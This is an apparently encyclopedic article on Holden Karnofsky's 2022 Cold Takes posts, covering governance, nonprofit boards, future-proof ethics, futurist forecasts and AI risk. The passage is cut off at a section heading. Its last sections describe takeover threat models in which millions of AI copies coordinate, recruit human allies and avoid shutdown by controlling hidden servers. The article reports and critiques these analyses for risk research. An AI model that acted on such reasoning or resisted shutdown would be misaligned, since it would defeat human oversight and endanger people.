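# Cold Takes in 2022: Holden Karnofsky on ethics, forecasting and the risk from AI

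## Karnofsky, his blog, and the posts on research, governance and boards

Cold Takes is a blog by Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who writes about ethics, the long-run future and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He started it in July 2021. The name refers to the age of the posts. According to the blog's *About (+highlights)* page, he wrote most of them at least a month before posting them.

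In 2022 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving that has funded work on AI risk since 2015. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Both organisations have close links to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He had also sat on the board of OpenAI, a leading AI company, from 2017 to 2021, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

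He later left Open Philanthropy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page lists a period at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. His wife is a co-founder and the president of the company. Their marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discloses, and affects how people read his views of AI companies.

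At Anthropic he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names him as the leader of the work on the third version, which came out on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one company slows down alone, less careful companies take the lead. Critics objected to what the company gave up. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists, among the abandoned commitments, one not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the release, Karnofsky wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy.

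### The most important century

Most of what Karnofsky wrote about AI in 2022 builds on a series from the previous year, "The Most Important Century". In outline the argument runs:

1. Within a few decades, people may develop AI that can greatly speed up science and technology.
2. Faster progress of that kind would bring a deeply unfamiliar world much sooner than most people imagine. *First Post* (2021), in which Karnofsky announced the series, singles out mind uploading, the running of a human mind on a computer.
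3. If that happens in this century, then how people handle the change could matter more than anything else in human history so far.

Transformative AI is his term for AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, and alignment research is work on preventing that.

For the first step he relied heavily on "biological anchors", a method that Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system by comparing it with the human brain and other biological quantities, and then asked when somebody could afford it. Her estimate is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a former colleague of both, recalls that the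 hypotheses Open Philanthropy's researchers were investigating were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and he cites Cotra's report as the work on "soon".

Karnofsky treated the case as still open. In a November 2021 post, he argued that biological anchors can bound the date of transformative AI but cannot pinpoint it. He labeled two other posts "weak point", one on full automation and the other on lock-in, the idea that arrangements made in such a period could last for a very long time.

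### The calendar of 2022

The index of Cold Takes lists 31 posts for 2022, very unevenly spread.

| Period | Posts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January to 12 April | 23 | Innovation in art and science, ethics, how to do research, governance |
| 9 to 30 June | 3 | Whether AI could defeat humanity, nonprofit boards, the record of past futurists |
| 5 September | 1 | Beta readers |
| 29 November to 22 December | 4 | AI risk |

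Only one of the first 23 posts, a page of links on alignment research, has AI in its title. Karnofsky published a series in January on why no modern musician has the standing of Beethoven, and a report in February on listening to the Beach Boys a lot. The ethics series also began in February.

Karnofsky explained the change in *Programming note* on 9 March. He had used up much of his backlog of drafts and wanted to spend time on "thorny, important-seeming questions" about making the best of the most important century. The note was his 19th post in ten weeks, and he published 12 more in the rest of the year. He usually posted with a delay, so his attention had probably moved to AI well before the blog's subject matter did. Some of the new work never reached the blog. He put the list of questions only on the EA Forum, a discussion site, because he thought it was of less general interest. The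 first of the nearcasting posts, on what to do if transformative AI arrives soon, appeared on the forums in late August, during the blog's long gap.

### The research questions

Karnofsky published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list of eleven questions, on 24 February 2022. He thought funders had few well-aimed ways to spend on AI risk because nobody had worked out what would help, and that this was a bigger constraint than a shortage of money or connections. In his view, a well-argued best guess on any of the questions could change that.

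Four questions concern alignment: how hard it will be, which experiments would shift that estimate, which clearly defined projects are useful, and which result would deserve a $1 billion prize. Another four concern strategy, such as how to weigh a near-perfect future against a world run by misaligned AI, or whether it matters which country develops advanced AI first. The last three concern "takeoff", the speed and manner of AI's arrival, and include how funders with a long-term outlook should invest. Karnofsky wrote that these funders held tens of billions of dollars, so an extra percentage point of annual return for ten years could be worth more than $1 billion.

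Karnofsky thought answers to these questions would be very valuable because they could determine what funders should do. If alignment is very hard, for example, funders should spend on persuading people of the danger and on getting companies and countries to cooperate. If it is fairly easy, they might do better to speed up whichever developers seem likely to use the technology wisely. These policies conflict, so a funder who does not know how hard alignment is cannot commit to either. Karnofsky also thought funders would gladly put up the money for the prize, but somebody first had to define an achievement that no one could win by a trick. Another question, which he and Luke Muehlhauser called the "AI deployment problem", is how and when to build and release powerful systems without knowing how safe they are or how close rivals have come.

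Karnofsky's first explanation for why nobody had answered these questions was that they are vague and intimidating. He also estimated that organisations with more than one person employed fewer than 20 people in total to work on such questions full-time, and he thought many institutions that seemed interested had constraints or cultures that kept them from the most important versions. Some people ruled themselves out because they lacked a technical background, but he believed a talented generalist could start from nothing and within a year become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment. He suggested that people who were unsure of themselves try the work in small steps, first picturing a day's work on a question and reading enough to begin. They could then try one day, to see whether they managed two hours of real concentration, and then four weeks, to see whether they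 managed about 60 hours.

One commenter doubted that anybody could do useful alignment research without understanding how AI systems gain their abilities, which would take far longer than a year. Another, who was considering grants for such work, had met many people who were glad for others to attempt the questions but few who had made a substantial effort themselves. That fits the shortage Karnofsky described, though it also suggests that encouragement alone would not end it. At least one reader took up a question, and by May had posted a study of whether interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside an AI model, is a clearly defined and useful line of research.

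In 2022 Karnofsky saw very little alignment research that was both relevant to the hardest parts of the problem and open to newcomers. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in July 2025, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen, many with clear goals. Part of the reason is that researchers can now train deceptive models on purpose and study them, so better AI systems probably contributed more to this change than better essays on strategy. It remained unclear how hard the problem is, and he gave roughly even odds that things would go well if humanity stays as reckless as it is.

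### Governance from scratch

One of the strategy questions is what an AI company should do as it nears transformative AI. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, published on 5 April, Karnofsky takes up the prior question of who in such a company should have the power to decide. He asks more generally what rules you would choose if you could set up a company, a nonprofit or a country in any way you liked. These rules would cover who decides, how they get the job and how the rules themselves can change. He was looking for designs that hardly anybody uses, so comparing presidential with parliamentary systems would not answer his question.

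His examples include:

- Sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot. A thousand randomly chosen Americans could spend several months, perhaps on full pay, studying the candidates for president and then vote on everyone's behalf.
- Proportional decision-making. At present a coalition with 51% of the votes in Congress can direct all of a $1 trillion budget. Under this rule a group with 20% of the votes would direct 20% of the money.
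- Quadratic voting. People vote on many issues at once and may cast extra votes where they care most, at a price that rises with the square of the number: two votes cost four times as much as one, and three cost nine times as much.
- A periodic reset. Every so many years voters choose a new constitution from the ten drafts with the most signatures, unless a supermajority stops the process.

The practical motive came from conversations with the heads of more than three organisations, such as AI companies, that found every standard structure inadequate. Shareholder control gives investors power over decisions that could change the world. A nonprofit board shuts investors out, which makes it hard to raise money. Founders who keep a majority of the votes are in effect dictators, and giving everyone in the world a vote makes little sense for a small company that few people have heard of. He saw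 founders take a common structure, make a few changes and hope to fix it later. He thought this was the right choice given how little anyone knew, but it worried him because redesign gets harder as more parties acquire a stake.

Karnofsky also had a more philosophical motive, because he regarded governance as roughly the right metaphor for moral uncertainty. Suppose someone is 20% convinced that preventing human extinction outweighs all else in ethics and 80% convinced of a more ordinary view. One proposal is to imagine a parliament with 20 members for the first view and 80 for the second. Under majority rule, the 20 would never win a vote against the 80. "Proportional chances voting" replaces majority rule with a lottery, so that a bill with 70% support has a 70% chance of passing. Since the smaller side might win the draw, it has something to offer, and the larger side has a reason to bargain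 with it beforehand. Karnofsky thought this mechanism had problems too.

He argued that no field puts all this together. He knew of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting methods, and of scattered proposals. He had not found any theory of when two legislative chambers work better than one or ten, or any systematic collection of what happened when companies, cooperatives or shared houses tried something odd. He asked readers to send whatever he had missed, so his claim is only that he looked and did not find such work. He also wrote little in the post about company law, which forbids some of these designs and may explain part of the sameness he complained of.

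### Why nonprofit boards work badly

In a footnote to that post, Karnofsky called the nonprofit board a weird system, and on 23 June he published a separate post on the subject, *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. A typical board has three to ten members, most of them with other jobs, who meet every few months. They can dismiss the chief executive or dissolve the organisation by majority vote, but in practice they mostly approve what the staff propose.

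He compares this with what he calls an ownership model. He thinks work goes well when one person has the power and time to do it, clear responsibility for the result, and something to lose if it goes badly. A chief executive usually has all four. Board members have the power, but they spend only a few hours a year on the role and know little about the organisation, and it is often unclear who is responsible for what. Company directors at least know that their job is to raise the value of the company, and shareholders can replace them. A nonprofit's mission statement is open to interpretation, and only the other board members can remove a board member.

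He advises boards to do a few things thoroughly and otherwise keep out of the way. The board's first duty is to judge the chief executive. It should also make up its own mind about its membership, anything that would reduce its powers, and risks that no future chief executive could undo. As rough thresholds, he suggests that a decision deserves the board's attention if it raises the chance of running out of money by ten percentage points or hands a third of the organisation's assets to a body outside the board's control. He thinks the best test of a board member is whether they would get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, that is good for the mission. He recommends regular reviews of the chief executive, scheduled sessions without staff, and a board member whose task is to talk to employees in confidence.

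Karnofsky based all this on experience. He was then on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's and had dealt with many more as a funder, but he gave no cases because real ones would have identified people. Readers disputed the claim about accountability in particular. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Nonprofit boards are weird* objected that large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them closely. Another forum reply, *What about democratically elected non-profit boards?*, pointed to nonprofits whose members elect the board. This arrangement, apparently more common in mainland Europe than in Britain or the United States, lets people outside the board remove a director.

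### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Until 2021 Karnofsky was on the board of OpenAI, a nonprofit that controlled a commercial business. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, seventeen months after the post, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

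Much of this fits the diagnosis. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another of the four and OpenAI's chief scientist when Altman was removed, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, drawing heavily on material from one other executive. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. If this one participant's recollection, two years later, is right, the board lacked the regular review of the chief executive and its own ways of learning from staff, both of which Karnofsky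 had recommended.

The case fits less well in two places. Karnofsky worried most about directors who would never make trouble, and these directors did. He also wrote that nonprofit board members have zero accountability. That was true under OpenAI's bylaws but false in practice, because the employees could walk out and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The LessWrong commenter's point about funders applies more strongly here than to small charities. Karnofsky had allowed for something like this in April, when he wrote in *Ideal governance* that habit and "soft power" can turn a formal structure into something quite different.

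## Future-proof ethics and the track record of futurists

In a series of posts that began in February 2022, Karnofsky examined the moral mistakes of earlier generations for clues about how to avoid new ones. In June he examined old predictions about technology to find out whether anyone can say something useful about the distant future. In both cases critics objected to the standard he used to judge the past.

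### The three pillars

Future-proof ethics means making ethical choices that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Karnofsky started from the poor record of common sense. People who followed the conventions of their time accepted slavery, denied women the vote and treated homosexuality as a crime, and people today may be making similar mistakes. He wanted to explain to outsiders why many effective altruists hold unusual views about animals and future generations, and to show effective altruists that their approach might be less future-proof than some of them assumed.

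The approach has three pillars:

- Systemization. You derive your ethical views from a few principles instead of judging each case by intuition. Intuitions often follow convenience or fashion, and it is easier to check a short list of principles for such distortions.
- Thin utilitarianism. Benefits and harms have consistent weights, so enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Karnofsky called it "thin" because it leaves out other utilitarian doctrines, such as the view that only pleasure and pain matter.
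- Sentientism. Any being able to feel pleasure or suffering counts ethically, including farm animals and perhaps some computer programs.

Together these lead to some uncomfortable conclusions. For example, if chickens can suffer, the billions of animals on factory farms might deserve more attention than many causes that feel more urgent. Karnofsky applied this system to choices such as where to donate, but he did not propose to live by it entirely, and he kept personal rules about honesty and keeping his word. He cited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, as a sign that the approach can work. Bentham, who died in 1832, argued for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the legalisation of homosexual acts long before most people agreed. He is only one example, and Karnofsky himself had reservations about this evidence.

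### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for thin utilitarianism comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Karnofsky explained it in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a long essay that he put on the EA Forum and not on the blog. He was looking for an "other-centered" ethics, based as far as possible on what other people need and want. He states four assumptions:

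1. There is a particular set of persons who matter ethically, and the goal of ethics is to benefit them.
2. For each person, it makes sense to say that some states of the world are better for them than others.
3. Expected utility is the right way to model both what is better for a person and what is ethically better overall. That is, you give each outcome a number for how good it is, multiply the number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.
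4. If one state of the world is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, you should always prefer it.

Anyone who accepts all four should try to maximise the expected value of

X = U1·W1 + U2·W2 + … + UN·WN

Here U1 is the first person's utility, or how good the state of the world is for that person, and W1 is the ethical weight that person receives, and so on up to person N. A benefit to a million similar people is therefore worth exactly a million times as much as the same benefit to one of them. Karnofsky calls such a group a "utility legion", and a large enough one outweighs everything else.

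The theorem does not supply the weights, which matters because utility has no natural unit. Suppose one option gives person A a utility of 10 and person B 20, and another gives A 25 and B 10. The second has the higher total, 35 against 30. But multiplying all of B's numbers by ten leaves B's preferences unchanged and gives the first option the higher total, 210 against 125. Karnofsky would set the weights by judgement, and thought any roughly reasonable choice would lead to most of the same controversial conclusions.

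He expected most readers to balk at the second and third assumptions, but he found the first and fourth the weakest. The first doesn't specify whether the set includes animals, computer programs and people who may never exist, and if the set is infinite, the mathematics probably fails. His objection to the fourth concerns promises. In one case, A has made a solemn promise to B. If A breaks it, A ends up with 50 and B with 10, and if A keeps it, A has 10 and B has 20. In a second case, there is no promise, and the two must decide who keeps an object they have found. If A keeps it, A has 49.9 and B has 10. If B keeps it, A has 10.1 and B has 20.

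Most people would probably let A have the object. Breaking the promise is slightly better for A than getting the object, and no worse for B. Keeping the promise is slightly worse for A than giving B the object, and no better for B. So anyone who would give A the object and accepts the fourth assumption must also approve of breaking the promise. Karnofsky was more confident that breaking a promise is wrong in itself than that it tends to have bad consequences, and said he would often keep a promise even if breaking it seemed certain to hurt nobody.

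### The button argument

In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Karnofsky argues for the same conclusion without the algebra. The post is a dialogue between "Utilitarian Holden" and "Non-Utilitarian Holden", and Karnofsky says both sides represent arguments he has had with himself. The utilitarian relies on the "win-win" principle, the fourth assumption above, and asks which of several buttons to press.

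1. Button 1 gives Person 1 a nice day at the beach. Button 2 gives Person 2 only a few hours there. Nothing else distinguishes the two people, so Button 1 is better.
2. Button 3 gives nobody any time at the beach, but it removes a 1-in-100-million risk that Person 2 will die in the prime of life. This sounds more important than a few hours of leisure. However, driving about two and a half miles carries roughly the same risk, and people who like the beach happily drive further than that. Button 2 is therefore better for Person 2 than Button 3, and it makes no difference to Person 1. By the win-win principle, it is better overall.
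3. Button 1A gives a 1-in-100-million chance that 100 million people will each get a day at the beach. Suppose Person 1 is one of these people and none of them knows which one. Each then has the same 1-in-100-million chance of a beach day under Button 1 as under Button 1A, so the two buttons are equally good.
4. Button 1A is therefore better than Button 3. Both involve a probability of 1 in 100 million, and removing it from both sides leaves 100 million beach days outweighing one person's death.

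The same reasoning applies to any small benefit and any harm, however terrible, as long as people would accept some tiny risk of the harm to get the benefit.

A critic could reject the second step and say that drivers ignore a risk that ought to stop them. Utilitarian Holden answers that, on that view of rationality, you should basically never leave the house. The third step is easier to resist. Some philosophers accept limited aggregation, the view that trivial benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. They compare what each individual stands to gain or lose. Under Button 1, one person stands to gain a whole day at the beach. Under Button 1A, nobody stands to gain more than a tiny chance of a day at the beach, which is much less than Person 2 stands to lose. The two buttons are equal only if large numbers can make up for small individual stakes, and these philosophers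 deny that they can. A critic could also reject the fourth step by holding that a certain death differs from a remote risk in kind as well as size, but this means giving up expected utility.

A good utilitarian reply is that if 100 million people each drive a few miles to the beach, about one will die on the way, yet hardly anyone thinks they should all stay at home. But those drivers each take a risk for their own benefit, whereas the argument allows one person to die for the benefit of others. Karnofsky's simplified version of the argument has people choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person they will turn out to be. This hides the difference between the two cases, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks the difference matters.

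The dialogue then turns to how to give away $1 billion when $2,000 spent on bednets prevents one child's death from malaria and $15,000 buys one American student a much better education. If the cost of preventing a death stayed at $2,000, Utilitarian Holden would spend the whole sum on bednets and prevent 500,000 deaths. The other Holden wants to diversify, as an investor would. Utilitarian Holden replies that diversification makes sense for the world's giving as a whole but not for each donor, and that the people who might benefit have no reason to care whether a particular donor's gift is risky. Karnofsky ended the post with "very mixed feelings".

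### Is moral progress only change?

Many readers rejected the idea of being ahead of one's time in ethics. They said that future generations will judge us harshly, just as we judge the past, but that this shows only that opinions change. They argued that calling the change progress is circular, because it judges the past by today's standards.

Karnofsky replied in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, noting that the objection came from two opposite camps. Some readers believed in objective moral truth and cared about that rather than the opinions of posterity. Others thought morality so subjective that nobody could improve it. Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", a position between the two. He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his present choices if he had learned and reflected more. He compares this to taste in art, which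 he considers subjective even though people can talk meaningfully about great art. He uses "moral progress" to mean only changes that the reader would regard as improvements, for example because they come from better knowledge or reasoning.

This answers part of the objection, since a future society that brought back slavery would not count as having progressed. But it does not provide an independent test, because Bentham's record is evidence of foresight only to people who share modern views on slavery and homosexuality. Karnofsky accepted this and told readers who saw the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change that the series would not be relevant to them.

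### Extra lives and deaths prevented

*Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, published in March, continues the dialogue between the two Holdens. Utilitarian Holden supposes that 10^18 people could live in the future if humanity survives and perhaps spreads across the galaxy. Even a 1% chance of this gives an expected 10^16 people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives, while a very successful donor today might prevent 10,000 deaths. His opponent replies that someone who never exists loses nothing, so extra people are neither good nor bad.

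Utilitarian Holden has two arguments against this neutral view. The first uses three possible worlds, with quality of life on a scale of ten:

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| A | 5 billion people at 8 |
| B | 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7 |
| C | 10 billion people at 8 |

B seems better than A, because the first 5 billion are better off and adding the extra people is supposed to be neutral. C seems better than B, because the worse-off half gains a lot and the other half loses little. So C is better than A, although the only difference between them is that C has more people. The second argument is that almost everyone wants to prevent lives so bad that the people living them would rather not exist. If those lives count against the future and good lives count for nothing, human extinction would be desirable.

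He therefore adopts the total view, which aims to maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. His opponent objects that, on this view, a world with 10^18 people in terrible suffering could be better than one with 10^18 happy people, provided it also contained enough lives barely worth living. Non-Utilitarian Holden ends up feeling trapped by the argument, and decides he does not need a consistent theory to give money away.

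Karnofsky sympathised with both. If these arguments were the only reason to work on preventing extinction, he would spend a chunk of $1 billion on it, but probably not most of it. He also doubted that a fully other-centered or future-proof ethics was possible. His concern about AI did not depend on the outcome of this debate, because he thought the risk was large and neglected enough to deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people it affects. *Saving lives vs creating lives*, an EA Forum post, offers the compromise that we have weak reasons to create a new life and stronger ones to help a person who already exists. Enough weak reasons add up, so this view also gives enormous importance to preventing extinction.

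### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most-important-century thesis is a long-range prediction, and the economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at making those. Karnofsky answered on 30 June in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

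Arb ignored the fiction. It went through 475 files of essays, books and interviews in about eight weeks, covering roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction. It worked with contractors to score each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something that was already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. The figures below cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and the percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

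| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov, who impressed Karnofsky most, predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke was right about as often, though his correct predictions were less striking, and Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky judged the three collectively "mediocre" but not clueless. He expected forecasts of transformative AI to be better because researchers had put far more work into them. Even if they were only as good as Asimov's, he thought that was enough reason to take the thesis seriously.

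He conceded that no benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. A 50% hit rate may be excellent or worthless depending on how hard the predictions were, and he left readers to judge the difficulty from examples. He also accepted that past forecasters had often been overconfident, but he treated this as a separate failing from having nothing useful to say.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post questioned some of Arb's scores. Heinlein had predicted that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb had marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. After a commenter objected, Arb's data collector changed the score to ambiguous and paid a $10 bounty, but the commenter still considered the prediction a clear miss. Another reader suspected selection bias, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked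 ridiculous may be less likely to become classics. A third thought serious reports might be less accurate than Asimov's guesses, because their writers also want to look respectable. The data collector answered that this bias seemed fairly small in Open Philanthropy's reports, and that the three novelists had a huge bias towards being entertaining.

### Dan Luu's review

The most thorough criticism came in September from Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger. According to Linch's EA Forum summary, *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), Luu argued that futurists' overall record is quite bad and that this counts against current attempts at long-range prediction.

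Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list and read their predictions strictly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, the best result among those whose predictions were precise enough to score. For comparison, he looked at people with deep knowledge of their own field. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, though most were for only five to ten years ahead. Luu admitted that he had picked the successful predictors from memory, which may have biased the comparison.

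Luu accused Karnofsky of overstating the futurists' accuracy. Arb had classed near misses as ambiguous, and Karnofsky had left ambiguous predictions out of his percentages, but Luu thought near misses should count as wrong. If every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Those scores are still much higher than those of the futurists Luu assessed, but he would also have rejected some of the predictions counted as correct, including statements that something "may well" happen. He made a similar complaint about Karnofsky's use of an assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The assessment added up ratings from volunteers who had skipped different questions, and by Luu's count only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true".

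One LessWrong reader removed the volunteers with large gaps in their answers and then counted three true predictions if the average rating had to be below 1.5, six using the median and 14 using the most common rating. Luu was therefore right about the method, but the result depends heavily on the rule for combining the ratings. The same reader argued that strict scoring treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true.

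Luu also doubted that the newer AI forecasts were more rigorous. He thought the biological anchors estimate depended heavily on a guess about how much cheaper computing would become, made by someone who wasn't an expert on computer chips. Ajeya Cotra's husband, who noted that he might be biased, replied that physics and past trends constrain that guess, and that uncertainty about how much computing power AI training needs matters more. He also found that Luu had greatly overstated how sensitive the estimate was to the guess, and Luu corrected the figure.

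More recent forecasts about AI have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Many people had accused a March 2025 article by Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, of repeating company hype about the prospects for AI by 2030. Yet its figures for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, were also too slow. Forecasts in a survey covering only 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard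 mathematics, against a result of 40.7%, though the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, another benchmark.

These forecasters were extending existing trends over a year or two, and most of the questions had a definite answer, whereas Asimov was writing 50 years ahead about technologies that did not exist. *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier informal survey, found that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, but often expected it too soon and rarely foresaw the social consequences. Karnofsky's summary of biological anchors put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. Todd's results suggest that such dates could be too late, but they come from a period of fast progress and are weak evidence of whether the trend will last for decades.

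## Why AI might defeat humanity, and why safety is hard to test

Biological anchors concerns when transformative AI might arrive. In three other posts from 2022, Karnofsky made independent claims about what might go wrong when it does: that AI systems could defeat all of humanity if they tried (9 June), that they might well try (29 November), and that people might not find out in time (8 December).

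### Could AI defeat humanity?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, "defeat" means that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky left aside why they would do so. He supposed that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considered whether they would succeed. If they would, he thought that was reason enough to worry, because very few things could end civilisation even if someone tried to use them that way.

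The usual argument that AI could defeat humanity, which Karnofsky took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, could improve itself, break into computers worldwide, manipulate people and invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky expected this to convince many readers, but he did not think the danger depended on superintelligence. His own argument requires only AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, as long as there are enough copies of it.

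He took his numbers from the biological anchors report and assumed that transformative AI arrives fairly early, around 2036:

1. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is about 300 million years of running time.

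The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That number equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population and is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run on less of it, and there might soon be billions of them.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute. Karnofsky's figure for running compute is a tenth of the report's central estimate, which makes the population ten times larger. But his figure for training compute is also low, because he assumed an early date, and he said the central estimates would give even more copies.

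More recent estimates are not far from his. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had the hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, calls it speculative. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That equals 50 million copies at human speed, or over 800 million if the company used all its computing power this way. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency first. Given these figures, the number of copies is the easier part of Karnofsky's argument to believe, and more depends on how much of a human's work each copy can do.

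In the EA Forum post *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist objected that nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrive within about a year, and that many industries might have little use for them. The critic still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and thought it did not need such large numbers.

Karnofsky answered three common objections. The first is that AI has no body. He replied that it could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and make money by trading. He added that people would rightly fear a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who were attacking civilisation over the internet. The second is that there would be a balance of power, since many companies and governments would have their own AI. Karnofsky thought this would not help if the AI systems had more in common with each other than with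 humans and joined forces. The third is that there would be warning signs. He expected some, but pointed out that people in civil wars and revolutions often start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also outlined several ways AI systems might avoid being switched off, mostly by gaining control of servers that humans could not find or would hesitate to attack.

The reply about the balance of power is the least satisfying, because it relies on the coordination Karnofsky assumed at the start. He said little about how AI systems would coordinate, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could email each other.

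Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (August 2022) questioned whether intelligence brings power at all. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. Most of that difference comes from knowledge and tools that a whole society has built up. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could quickly outdo everyone. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's version, in which the AI population is itself the size of a society. But Grace also noted that the owners of AI systems would probably keep what the systems earn, so a large AI workforce might not have large resources of its own.

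### Trade instead of conflict

Matthew Barnett, in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), argued that even a misaligned AI would usually do better by working within human institutions than by fighting. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, for example, could work for a human and spend its wages on paperclips, leaving both better off. A more capable AI would earn more. An attempt to take over the world might fail, and a plot that needs many allies is likely to leak. Barnett added that AI systems would have reason to respect property because each will be obsolete one day, and they would not want to set a precedent that the strong may rob the obsolete.

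This assumes that AI systems can own things and enforce agreements. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), law professor Peter Salib proposes giving them the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. He argues that without such rights, humans and AI systems each have a strong reason to disable the other first. The rights would let both sides gain from a long series of small trades, and they would lose those gains by going to war.

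Readers of Barnett's post objected that humans trade with each other and still keep animals in factory farms. Barnett replied that animals cannot make contracts and do not share our legal system. That is a real difference, but it might not last if AI systems came to depend on each other and no longer needed anything from humans. They could then protect property among themselves and leave humans out. Karnofsky had similarly written in 2022 that AI systems might find agreements with each other easier to verify and enforce than agreements with people. The case for trade is therefore strongest while humans control much of what AI systems need and a takeover is likely to fail.

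### Why AI might aim to defeat humanity

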